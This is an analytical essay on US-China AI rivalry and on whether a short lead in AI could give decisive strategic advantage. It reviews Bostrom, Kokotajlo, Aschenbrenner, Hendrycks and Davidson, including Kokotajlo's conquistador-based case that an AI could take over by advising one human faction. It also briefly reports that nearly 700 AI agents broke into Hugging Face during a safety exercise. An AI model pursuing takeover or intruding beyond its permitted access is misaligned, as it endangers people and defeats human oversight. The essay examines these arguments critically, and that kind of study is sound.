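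The American lead is much larger in money than in models. Private investment in AI in 2024 came to $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out Chinese government spending, estimated at $56 billion in 2025. But four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned in early 2026 to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. According to the White House paper, the United States also had 74 percent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, though the data cover only a tenth to a fifth of the total.

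Nobody has a good measure of whether the United States or China uses AI more. About 10 percent of American firms used it to produce goods or services in September 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The council's international comparisons rely partly on visits to ChatGPT and use of Claude, neither of which is offered in China.

Chinese firms lead in models that anyone can download and adapt. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. China also leads in mass-producing robots, and one firm, Unitree, built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Download and production figures show what Chinese firms can supply, but they don't measure how much AI increases a Chinese factory's output.

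### Talks, and calls to slow down

In May 2026 Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China announced an "AI Dialogue". The two texts, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly the same in content. Both governments promised a channel for AI incidents. In November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

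The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Triolo's example is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. In a similar incident in July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The plan is far more modest than the Baruch Plan of 1946, and easier to accept, because it wouldn't require either side to stop building anything.

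On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed managing. But when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

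Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden had covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

The dispute over chips continued. China's foreign and commerce ministries had just objected to the new rule on renting chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia, which had lobbied for years against strict controls, announced tighter checks. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026) reports that foreign companies specialising in renting out AI computing power will have to use software that verifies where Nvidia's chips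 are. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before a Senate committee on 3 December.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be about as much as the two governments can achieve for now. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Whether it is a race

Trump has said that America started the AI race and is going to win it. Chan thinks this picture is wrong about China. He says its policymakers are running "several different AI races", in cheap models, adoption and robots, and are not aiming for AGI. American conduct doesn't look much like a race to AGI either, because the government approved 900,000 chips for China, which it would probably not have done if it cared only about reaching AGI first.

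China may, however, be avoiding a race because it doesn't yet have the resources to compete. Chan himself says that Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency largely because they lack chips and capital. Their behaviour during this shortage is poor evidence of what China would do if it had plenty of both. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI. Chan also compares China's chip programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and an effort of that kind suggests a larger aim than cheaper customer service.

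The two governments' aims may matter less than Chan supposes. Leicht argues that in cyberattacks or financial trading, an AI is good enough only if it can beat the opponent's. States that want only to protect themselves may therefore still have to keep up with the best.

"Race" is a fair word for the competition over the most advanced chips and models, where each country judges itself against the other. The word is misleading when applied to adoption, because a Chinese hospital benefits from AI whether or not an American one has it. A hospital can also run a small model on Huawei's chips, so the American controls do little to stop the uses that Chinese plans emphasise. The controls can protect a lead of about six months in the best models, so their value depends on how much a state could do in that time.

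## Arguments that a short lead in AI could decide everything, 2014 to 2026

Some writers think a six-month lead in AI could decide who controls the world. They first imagined a single AI outgrowing everyone else, and by 2024 they were applying this reasoning to American policy towards China. The most detailed version of the argument relies on industrial history, and its author later withdrew a central part of the argument.

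### Bostrom's frontrunner

Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that a project that reached it months before anyone else might have time to stop every rival. The leader's advantage depends largely on how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. If it takes a week and the second project is six months behind, the first finishes the transition before the second begins it. If it takes ten years, both projects are partway through for most of that time, and the leader is only slightly stronger.

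Bostrom thought the leader might win even without such a sudden leap. At first, people do most of the work of improving an AI, and rival projects learn from much of the same research. After a point he called the crossover, the AI does most of the work itself. Suppose outside research gives every project 10 units of improvement a month. The leader's AI adds another 5 units in the first month and doubles its contribution every month after that. After six months the leader has gained 375 units, while a rival whose AI does not yet contribute has gained 60.

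Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubted that a small project could get so far. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed a team with a billion dollars a year that became 10,000 times as productive. Christiano pointed out that the team would still have only a modest share of world output. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces, which spent about 1.8 trillion dollars that year. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs.

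The group also discussed why the United States had not used its atomic monopoly to rule the world. One member, drawing on Bostrom, answered that people avoid large risks, so a government with even odds of ruling the world or losing everything would probably decline the gamble, but an AI might accept it.

### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one AI project might get far enough ahead to take over the world even without a sudden leap. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together.

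Kokotajlo compared the power of states using chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91 percent of the available points. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points stronger than the whole world had been 30 years earlier. He suggested imagining the Germany of 1939 transported to 1910, and cited how quickly warships and aircraft became obsolete and how small European forces beat large empires. He concluded that a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.

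If progress runs ten times faster, a lead of 3 years contains as much progress as 30 years did before, and if it runs a hundred times faster, so does a lead of 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

Kokotajlo then explained how one project could get so far ahead even though the rest of the world invents more. In his model, each project can use all public ideas plus the ones it keeps to itself. The project with the most secrets therefore leads, even if its rivals together discover ten times as much. He expected research to speed up far more than leaks and spying, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. Investors might also support a secretive company for years before it made a profit. He thought Britain's laws against exporting machines had failed because an entire economy leaks much more than one AI project.

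He put the chance that some project would gain the ability to take over at 30 percent or more. In his sketch of how it might happen, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, but those six months now bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. His own range of speeds would give only 5 to 50 years. To fit thirty years of progress into six months, progress would have to run 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

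### Whether thirty years would have been enough

No state has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others in everything, so the first premise is hard to test. Germany in 1939 is a reasonable example. By Maddison's estimates, its economy that year was about a seventh the size of the world economy in 1913. In 1910, its bombers would have met almost no anti-aircraft guns and no fighter that could catch them.

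A modern army depends on the economy around it. Germany in 1939 relied on imported oil, ores and rubber, and if it had been placed in the world of 1910, that world would have had trouble supplying them. Romania, later Germany's main foreign source of oil, produced only about a quarter as much in 1910 as in 1939. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its supplies ran out, and then converted the industry there within a year or two. He may be right about Europe, because most of the German army still marched on foot and pulled its guns with horses. But its 30-year lead was in tanks and aircraft, which needed fuel, and it would have needed many more ships to reach the United States.

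Some of Kokotajlo's other evidence is exaggerated, such as his suggestion that one ship of a new type could beat all the world's older ships together. HMS *Dreadnought* carried about 80 shells for each of its ten heavy guns, and at Jutland British ships scored hits with roughly 3 percent of the heavy shells they fired. At that rate, 800 shells would score about 24 hits, too few to sink fifty old battleships.

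Britain is a more useful test than an imaginary Germany. Its industrial lead of 25 to 50 years over its European neighbours would not have let it conquer France, let alone the world. That lead was in spinning and ironmaking, whereas Kokotajlo's premise also requires a 30-year lead in weapons.

Even a lead in weapons may not be enough to rule. In 2001 most of the Taliban's heavy weapons came from a war that had ended in 1989, but the Taliban still outlasted the Americans.

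The division also has a weakness, because some things may speed up less than others. Kokotajlo relies on this when he says that spies will not get much faster. Factories, test ranges and military training may not get much faster either. Suppose a country designs a new weapon four months before its rival, and both take eighteen months to build a factory for it. The leader then has the weapon to itself for four months, and the number it can make in that time may be small. The United States had only nine atomic bombs more than a year after Hiroshima.

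### The mistake in the argument

Within a few months, Kokotajlo decided that he too had made an error, by confusing a lead measured in unshared ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leading project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival needs 3 years to catch up. If progress then becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years, so the leader loses nine-tenths of its lead in time even though it has kept all its secrets.

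To stay 3 years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 unshared ideas. It could get them by making most of the world's discoveries itself, but a leading project usually makes only a small share. Suppose the world produces 5,000 new ideas during the speed-up, and the leader finds a tenth of them and keeps them secret. Its stock of unshared ideas would grow from 300 to 800, but its lead would shrink from 3 years to 0.8 years.

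This leaves open whether power depends on ideas or on time. When a reader asked Kokotajlo about this, he said that his model was crude and that ideas might be the better measure. If so, the speed-up neither weakens nor strengthens a leader with 300 ideas. On Kokotajlo's premise, conquering the world took 30 years of industrial-era progress, which is 3,000 ideas at 100 a year. A project with 300 has a tenth of what it needs, however fast everyone is moving.

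The leader therefore has to collect another 2,700 secrets. How long this takes depends on what share of the world's discoveries it makes. The table assumes that the leader keeps all of its own discoveries secret, that nothing leaks and that its rival has no secrets.

| Leader's share of new ideas | New ideas the world must produce | Years at 1,000 ideas a year | Years at 10,000 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|---|
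| 10 percent | 27,000 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 30 percent | 9,000 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 percent | 5,400 | 5.4 | 0.54 |

Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably still get far enough ahead for its lead to be decisive. He withdrew the argument that an ordinary lead would become decisive just because progress sped up, but still thought a decisive lead was possible.

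Counting ideas also ignores that some matter more than others in war. In 1945 the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in many things, but the atomic bomb mattered more than the rest combined. One method of disabling an enemy's radar might bring a large military advantage even if a hundred secret ways to train a model more cheaply brought none.

### Countries and companies

Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time if technology and the economy sped up. He disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about companies. A company needs chips, electricity and other firms' inventions, and it pays for them by selling its own. If it hides its best technology, competitors that sell theirs will soon have more money for computing power and research.

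Starting size makes a large difference. To match the rest of the world, a project that spends a billion dollars a year, about one part in 100,000 of world output, must double nearly 17 times relative to everyone else, while a country with a quarter of world output only has to triple.

There are ways around Christiano's objection. A company can sell its AI's answers without selling the AI, though rivals can learn a good deal from those answers by distillation. A government can fund a secret project with taxes. Kokotajlo also thought a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and persuasion. The state's size would then be an advantage to the company.

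### The conquistadors as a model

Kokotajlo also argues from cases in which small forces beat large ones. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he argues that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque succeeded with few men, little knowledge of the places they attacked and weapons that were better but not overwhelmingly so. They also quarrelled constantly with other Spaniards and Portuguese. He concludes that an AI might take over the world without miraculous technology.

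Kokotajlo attributes the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to strategic and diplomatic cunning as well as weapons. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, Kokotajlo argues, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the cunning came from experience, since the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for a century and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. In his view, an AI could gain the same kind of advantage by giving one human faction better advice than its enemies had, and so end up in charge.

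Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, replied that disease was the main reason Europeans conquered the Americas. He pointed out that they could not conquer the interior of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo answered that Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him. Barnett thought this was why Albuquerque took only ports. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but removed it after reading three long histories of the conquests. He reaffirmed his original opinion in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

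His choice of cases is a more serious problem. The conquistadors had quite a few failures, though he says they did not have many. Albuquerque himself lost at Calicut, fever destroyed Barreto's expedition on the Zambezi, and Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese twice. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. The successes show that a small force can sometimes take over a large state, which is all that Kokotajlo strictly claims, but they are little evidence of how often it happens.

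The analogy also fits an unfamiliar AI better than a rivalry between governments. Atahualpa let Pizarro's 168 men approach because he did not know what they could do. But the United States and China have studied each other's AI for years, and each expects the other to use it.

### Superintelligence and American strategy

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the short-lead argument to the United States and China. He wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He thought a lead of a few months could be enough, because that time could separate an AI of roughly human ability from a much stronger one during a rapid intelligence explosion (quoted in Amadori, Behrens et al., *The three main doctrines on the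 future of AI*, 2025).

Aschenbrenner expected such an AI to bring superhuman hacking, billions of drones and much better missile defence, and thought that even a nuclear-armed rival would be helpless. Missile defence is a good test of this claim because the arithmetic is simple. Suppose China fires 600 warheads, and each American interceptor has a 60 percent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fires seven interceptors at every warhead, about one warhead gets through. That takes 4,200 interceptors, and in 2025 the United States had 44 against long-range missiles. Aschenbrenner thought robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool all seven, and China could see the factories and build more warheads, or put them on drones and ships.

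Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety reasons, because a country far ahead could slow down and check that its AI was under control without being overtaken. He proposed that once the United States was certain to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on its own AI. Like the Baruch Plan, the proposal is flawed because it requires the weaker side to trust the stronger one.

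Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, of the RAND research institute, were more cautious in 2025. They listed five national security problems that AGI might create. One was a "wonder weapon" that would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, for example by disabling an enemy's ability to retaliate. Another was a gradual shift in economic and military strength, which would favour countries that made good use of AI whether or not they invented it. They argued that governments should prepare for the possibility of a wonder weapon, but did not predict that one would appear.

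All these arguments depend on a government being able to control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts who expect superintelligence soon also expect people to lose control of it, in which case no country wins the race. Even an obedient AI might not serve the country that paid for it. An engineer could hide a back door in the system, or a few officials could use the AI to seize power at home.

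### Deterrence by sabotage

If a lead of a few months could decide everything, the country behind would have a strong reason to attack first. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, based a proposal on this argument in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. Amadori and colleagues quote their warning that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence could be as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

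Hendrycks and his co-authors think that no great power would allow a rival to reach that position. Its spies could sabotage the rival's training runs. If that failed, its hackers could attack the data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. Because every government can expect this response, none should try for sole control. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. To make it more stable, they advise governments to state which actions would provoke which response. They also want the largest data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

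Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, while its progress is still partly a guess. Suppose a government counts a rival's decisive lead as a loss of 100, thinks the rival has a one in five chance of getting one, and expects sabotage to halve that chance. Sabotage then reduces the government's expected loss by 10, so it should attack only if it expects reprisals to do less harm than that. If it puts the rival's chance at one in fifty, sabotage reduces the expected loss by only 1. The threat of sabotage is therefore believable only if governments accept the short-lead argument, and many may not.

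Past governments have been reluctant to take this kind of risk. The United States did not attack the Soviet atomic programme, although several prominent people urged it to. Covert sabotage is easier to order, but it seldom ends a programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

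A short delay could be more valuable in AI. If the United States is six months ahead, sabotage that delays it by six months erases its lead. But the leader can also sabotage its pursuers, and better AI may make it better at hacking, so sabotage might widen the gap that Hendrycks and his co-authors hope it would close.

### Electricity and the slow spread of military AI

Most of these writers compare AI with a weapon. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares it with electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed armed forces through many separate improvements, such as searchlights, telephones, radio and electric systems for firing a ship's guns together. Electricity also made factories more productive. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was making 30,000 a year by the end of the war.

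Contemporaries expected something more dramatic, and several predicted rays or machines that would kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. But the American naval officer Bradley Fiske, who had invented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness. Ding and Dafoe think forecasts of AI weapons may be just as wrong.

The improvements also took a long time to spread. In 1914, more than forty years after the first practical generator, only about half of the British battle fleet had centrally directed guns. The German air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to make full use of it, partly because captains did not want to receive orders from the shore. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the same timetable from its breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest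 military effects could come as late as the 2050s.

Ding and Dafoe expect countries with many ordinary engineers to benefit most, as in Ding's economic theory, and they test this on Russia. The Russian army had promoted electrical research for decades, and in 1904 Russian forces were the first to jam an enemy's radio in war. But Russia had few electrical firms or technicians. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of its two armies had 25 telephones. The Germans listened to uncoded Russian radio messages and captured about 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe argue that Russia's general poverty can't be the whole explanation, since it would also have held back the country's submarines, which were nearly as good as Britain's.

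The submarine comparison is only suggestive, because a poor country can concentrate its few good engineers on 18 submarines more easily than it can equip an army of millions with telephones. Russia also relied on Germany for submarine engines. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one technology is a narrow basis for a general theory, and that countries may now adopt inventions faster than they did a century ago.

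If Ding and Dafoe are right about the pace, a six-month lead in the best models is worth very little. An armed force that needs fifteen years to absorb a new technology gains more from training its engineers than from getting the technology half a year early. The comparison with electricity is weakest for software. A navy had to rewire every ship to use electricity, but a small team could use a superior AI to break into an enemy's networks without retraining anyone else. The delays Ding and Dafoe describe would hardly slow such an attack. To be decisive, though, the attack would have to disable an enemy's nuclear forces as well as its power stations, and keep them disabled while the attacker imposed its terms.

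## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world through AI

Disabling an enemy's nuclear forces is a very risky way to dominate it. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He concluded that the United States or China probably could, but only with a large, well-organised effort to keep its technology from spreading.

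### The growth equation

Davidson draws his charts of superexponential growth with one equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*(*t*) is a country's output after *t* years, *Y*₀ is its output at the start, and *k* is a constant. The economy's growth rate is *k* times its output, so the growth rate doubles when output doubles. Suppose a country starts with an output of 1 and grows at 3 percent a year, which makes *k* 0.03. Its output takes about 17 years to double, then 8 years to double again, then 4. After 33 years its output would be infinite. No real economy can do that, so the equation can only describe the period before energy, raw materials or some other limit slows growth.

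A second country with the same *k* and an output of 1.5 starts out growing at 4.5 percent.

| Year | Smaller economy | Larger economy | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 15 | 6 |
| 22 | 2.9 | 150 | 51 |

Davidson also gives a simpler example. At 3 percent growth, an economy 50 percent larger than another is 14 years ahead, because the smaller one needs that long to reach its size. If both follow the same path, the smaller one is always where the larger one was 14 years before. Once the larger economy has been doubling every two years for 14 years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large, and produces over 99 percent of the two countries' combined output. (On his own equation the lead is only 11 years, because the smaller economy speeds up on the way, but the gap still becomes enormous.)

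The example assumes that each country speeds up only when its own economy is large enough. If AI made both economies double every two years from the same day, the larger one would stay 50 percent larger, but its lead would shrink from 14 years to 14 months. Kokotajlo withdrew his argument about leads measured in years for much the same reason. Davidson's argument therefore depends on whether a country's growth comes from its own size or from technology that others can use too.

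### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument, beginning with trade. Countries that trade freely grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded among themselves, their larger combined economy would outgrow the American one. A country with more than half of world output could threaten to stop trading unless it got terms that preserved its lead, because it would pull ahead even without trade. The United States can't make that threat, because its share of world output would fall towards zero without trade.

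Davidson says that the United States and its allies already have more than half of world GDP. His figures are 25 percent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, which total 50.5 percent. South Korea and Taiwan would add about two points. But these shares are calculated at market exchange rates. When adjusted for price differences between countries, the combined share of the six is less than 40 percent.

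Even a country with half of world output would depend on others for essential goods such as advanced chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML has learned about making chip machinery. Davidson supposes a sudden break would cut everyone's output to a third. The United States would keep its majority, and it would recover the loss in about 19 months if output were doubling every year, or in 11 days if output were doubling every week. He thinks a country might accept this loss to gain lasting dominance, but would more likely cut its ties gradually so that its output never fell.

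His example depends on everyone losing equally. Suppose the United States produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output before the break. If its output falls by two-thirds and the rest of the world's falls by one-third, the United States produces 20 units and the rest of the world about 27, so it no longer has a majority. A country that cut itself off from many others would probably lose more than they did, because they could still trade with one another.

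### Why copying is the hardest objection to answer

Davidson finds diffusion a much stronger objection than trade or self-sufficiency. Those make it harder for a country to outgrow the world, but copying stops the gap from widening at all, because followers that imitate the leader need not stay 14 years behind.

Even a little information can help an imitator. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a chart showing that the model did better with more computing time. Davidson thinks the chart alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Other countries can also buy a robot or a chip and take it apart.

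He expects most new factories to be outside the United States even if American AI is far ahead. AI would make mental work cheap, but mental work is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are in other countries. American AI companies would therefore compete to tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation of robots there. If a single American company sold the AI, it might keep most of the profit, but if several companies competed to sell it, the German firms might keep most of the profit instead.

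Each sale of AI to a German firm would make the United States richer but reduce its later share of world output, because other German firms would learn from what the first one bought. The American seller has no reason to care about that later share. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to ban such sales or charge foreign buyers for everything their countries would learn from them.

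Forethought suggests two ways this could happen. A small group might seize power in the United States and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy as a single organisation. Or the United States and its allies might extend their chip controls and deny AGI to authoritarian countries. The existing chip controls have leaked badly even though they cover only a few products from a handful of companies, and controls on AGI would have to cover far more. Davidson himself is unsure whether copying would keep the American share below 90 percent.

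Davidson's last objection is that a successful bloc would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. He answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The second answer is more convincing, since firms in allied countries had to wait for Anthropic's Claude Mythos along with everyone else.

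### Britain's eightfold rise

Davidson uses Britain to show how a country with a quarter of world output might come to produce more than half. He says Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce about 72 percent of the total. China, starting from a fifth, would produce two-thirds.

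He puts Britain's share of world output at 1 percent in 1500 and 8 percent in 1900. More than half of that period came before the invention of the spinning jenny, and by Maddison's estimates Britain already had 3 percent in 1700. The table applies Britain's gains over three periods to an American share of 25 percent. It measures those gains by the ratio of British output to the rest of the world's, because a 25 percent share can't grow eightfold.

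| Period | Britain's share of world output | Growth of British output relative to the rest of the world | Equivalent American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900 | 1 to 8 percent | 8.6 times | 74 percent |
| 1700–1870 | 3 to 9 percent | 3.2 times | 52 percent |
| 1820–1870 | 5 to 9 percent | 1.9 times | 39 percent |

The period from 1700 to 1870 is the fairest comparison, because it covers the Industrial Revolution and some decades before it. It would take the United States to just over half of world output, a far less secure result than 72 percent. The estimate for 1700 is uncertain, and a small change in it would put the result below half.

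Much of Britain's rise also came from having more people. Between 1500 and 1900 its population grew about tenfold, while the world's grew less than fourfold. This faster population growth accounts for a factor of almost three in Britain's rise, and output per person accounts for another factor of almost three. AI systems could take the place of the extra people, as Davidson expects, but other countries could run AI systems too.

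Britain never came close to outgrowing the rest of the world. Its share of world output peaked at less than a tenth, and by then its neighbours were catching up.

### Resources in space

A lead gained through faster growth could disappear when growth stopped. If the largest economy reached the limits of technology, a rival 14 years behind on the same path would catch up 14 years later. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet controls, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold if it had enough raw materials.

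It is unclear whether the leading country would capture a larger share of the solar system's resources than its share of world output. A country with 60 percent of world output might capture only 60 percent of those resources, particularly if others noticed and raced to join in. Space would then not make any country dominant. But if a country already had 90 percent of world output and took 90 percent of the new resources, it would keep that advantage even after others copied its technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, though a country that strong could probably ignore it.

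Forethought's later note *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might seize space resources, stop others from following and become a world government in practice, but that other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they got a copy of the AI. It therefore favours a project run by several democracies under a temporary agreement that gives countries outside the project large benefits and guarantees their independence.

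Economic size also gives a country less power over a nuclear-armed state. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't give orders to either. Davidson has acknowledged that he overlooked this. He expects that a country so far ahead would eventually find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, but that brings back the military problem his argument was meant to avoid.

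### A small state or a single company

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that copying would barely slow the leader down. As in 2019, he expected spies and engineers to keep working at human speed. If one country were inventing things at 100 times the normal rate, its products would be obsolete before anyone else had worked out how to make them. Secrets would also leak less once AI did the research, because few people would know them. He concluded that even a small state such as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

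Davidson answered that the followers would also have AI, either their own or bought from the leader, and could use it to copy faster. Most of the disagreement is about how good that AI would be. Davidson accepted that in a very fast intelligence explosion, German firms using Chinese AI six months behind the best might be unable to keep up. But he thought improvements in software would eventually run out, and that followers could then get equally good AI while there was still time to build robots and factories. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the world's useful machinery by that point.

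Kokotajlo had difficulty making his example of Israel plausible. He first imagined it with 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States with more than ten times as much, but dropped this version because the United States would catch up too quickly. In the version he kept, he assumed that the United States would need another six months to build superintelligence, which he called unlikely.

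A small state would also need things that only foreigners make. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for a rival to offer better ones. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because ASML keeps important knowledge on offline computers and in its engineers' heads.

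Davidson also considered whether one AI company could outgrow everyone else. He supposed the company buys a trillion dollars' worth of machinery and has nine months before others match its AI. The rest of the world has about 400 trillion dollars' worth, so the company's machinery would have to double every month to overtake it in that time. Davidson expects machinery to take about a year to double soon after AGI arrives, which would leave the company with only 1.7 trillion dollars' worth after nine months. He later thought the company had a better chance, because the nine months should start after AI has finished its fastest improvement, when robots might reproduce much more quickly.

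### Hanson's older precedents

The economist Robin Hanson expects even faster growth than Davidson's example requires, but doubts that one country would keep the benefits. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes history as a series of long periods of steady growth. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years under farming. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. If growth speeds up by a similar factor again, world output would double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson writes "a week to a month", but his ratios give the longer times.) He expects machines that can do most human mental work to cause this change.

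Hanson argues that the gains from these transitions were shared more widely each time. History broadly fits this claim. Early modern humans replaced nearly all other kinds of human. Farmers soon made up most of the world's population, but some hunters took up farming or married into farming communities. Industry started in Britain, but Belgium, Germany and Japan adopted it while remaining independent.

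One reason to expect sharing is that improvements to a technology mostly come from the many people who build and use it, so they are hard for one group to monopolise. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson might change his view of intelligence if he saw examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a whole system. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued about this in an online debate. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that claimed its costs would soon be low enough to take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an invention as important as the animal brain.

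Hanson's pattern rests on only a few transitions. *Outside View of Singularity* counts "perhaps four", even after adding the evolution of animal brains. Industry also spread very unevenly. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), output per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

### How late adopters might fare

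*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models what would happen to poor countries if AI caused rapid growth in rich ones. In the model, machines take over a task once they do it more cheaply than people. A robot that costs 50,000 dollars a year would save money in Seattle if it replaced a worker who costs 65,000, but it would lose money in Malawi's capital, where the worker might cost 2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often have unreliable electricity.

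In the model, each country has a fixed delay, which is the number of times machine costs must halve before it catches up, multiplied by the years each halving takes. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour as they are in the leading country, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years. In the main scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully and eventually grow at 18 percent a year. With a ten-year delay, average income in developing countries after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. As in Davidson's example, the same delay leads to a much larger gap in output when growth is faster.

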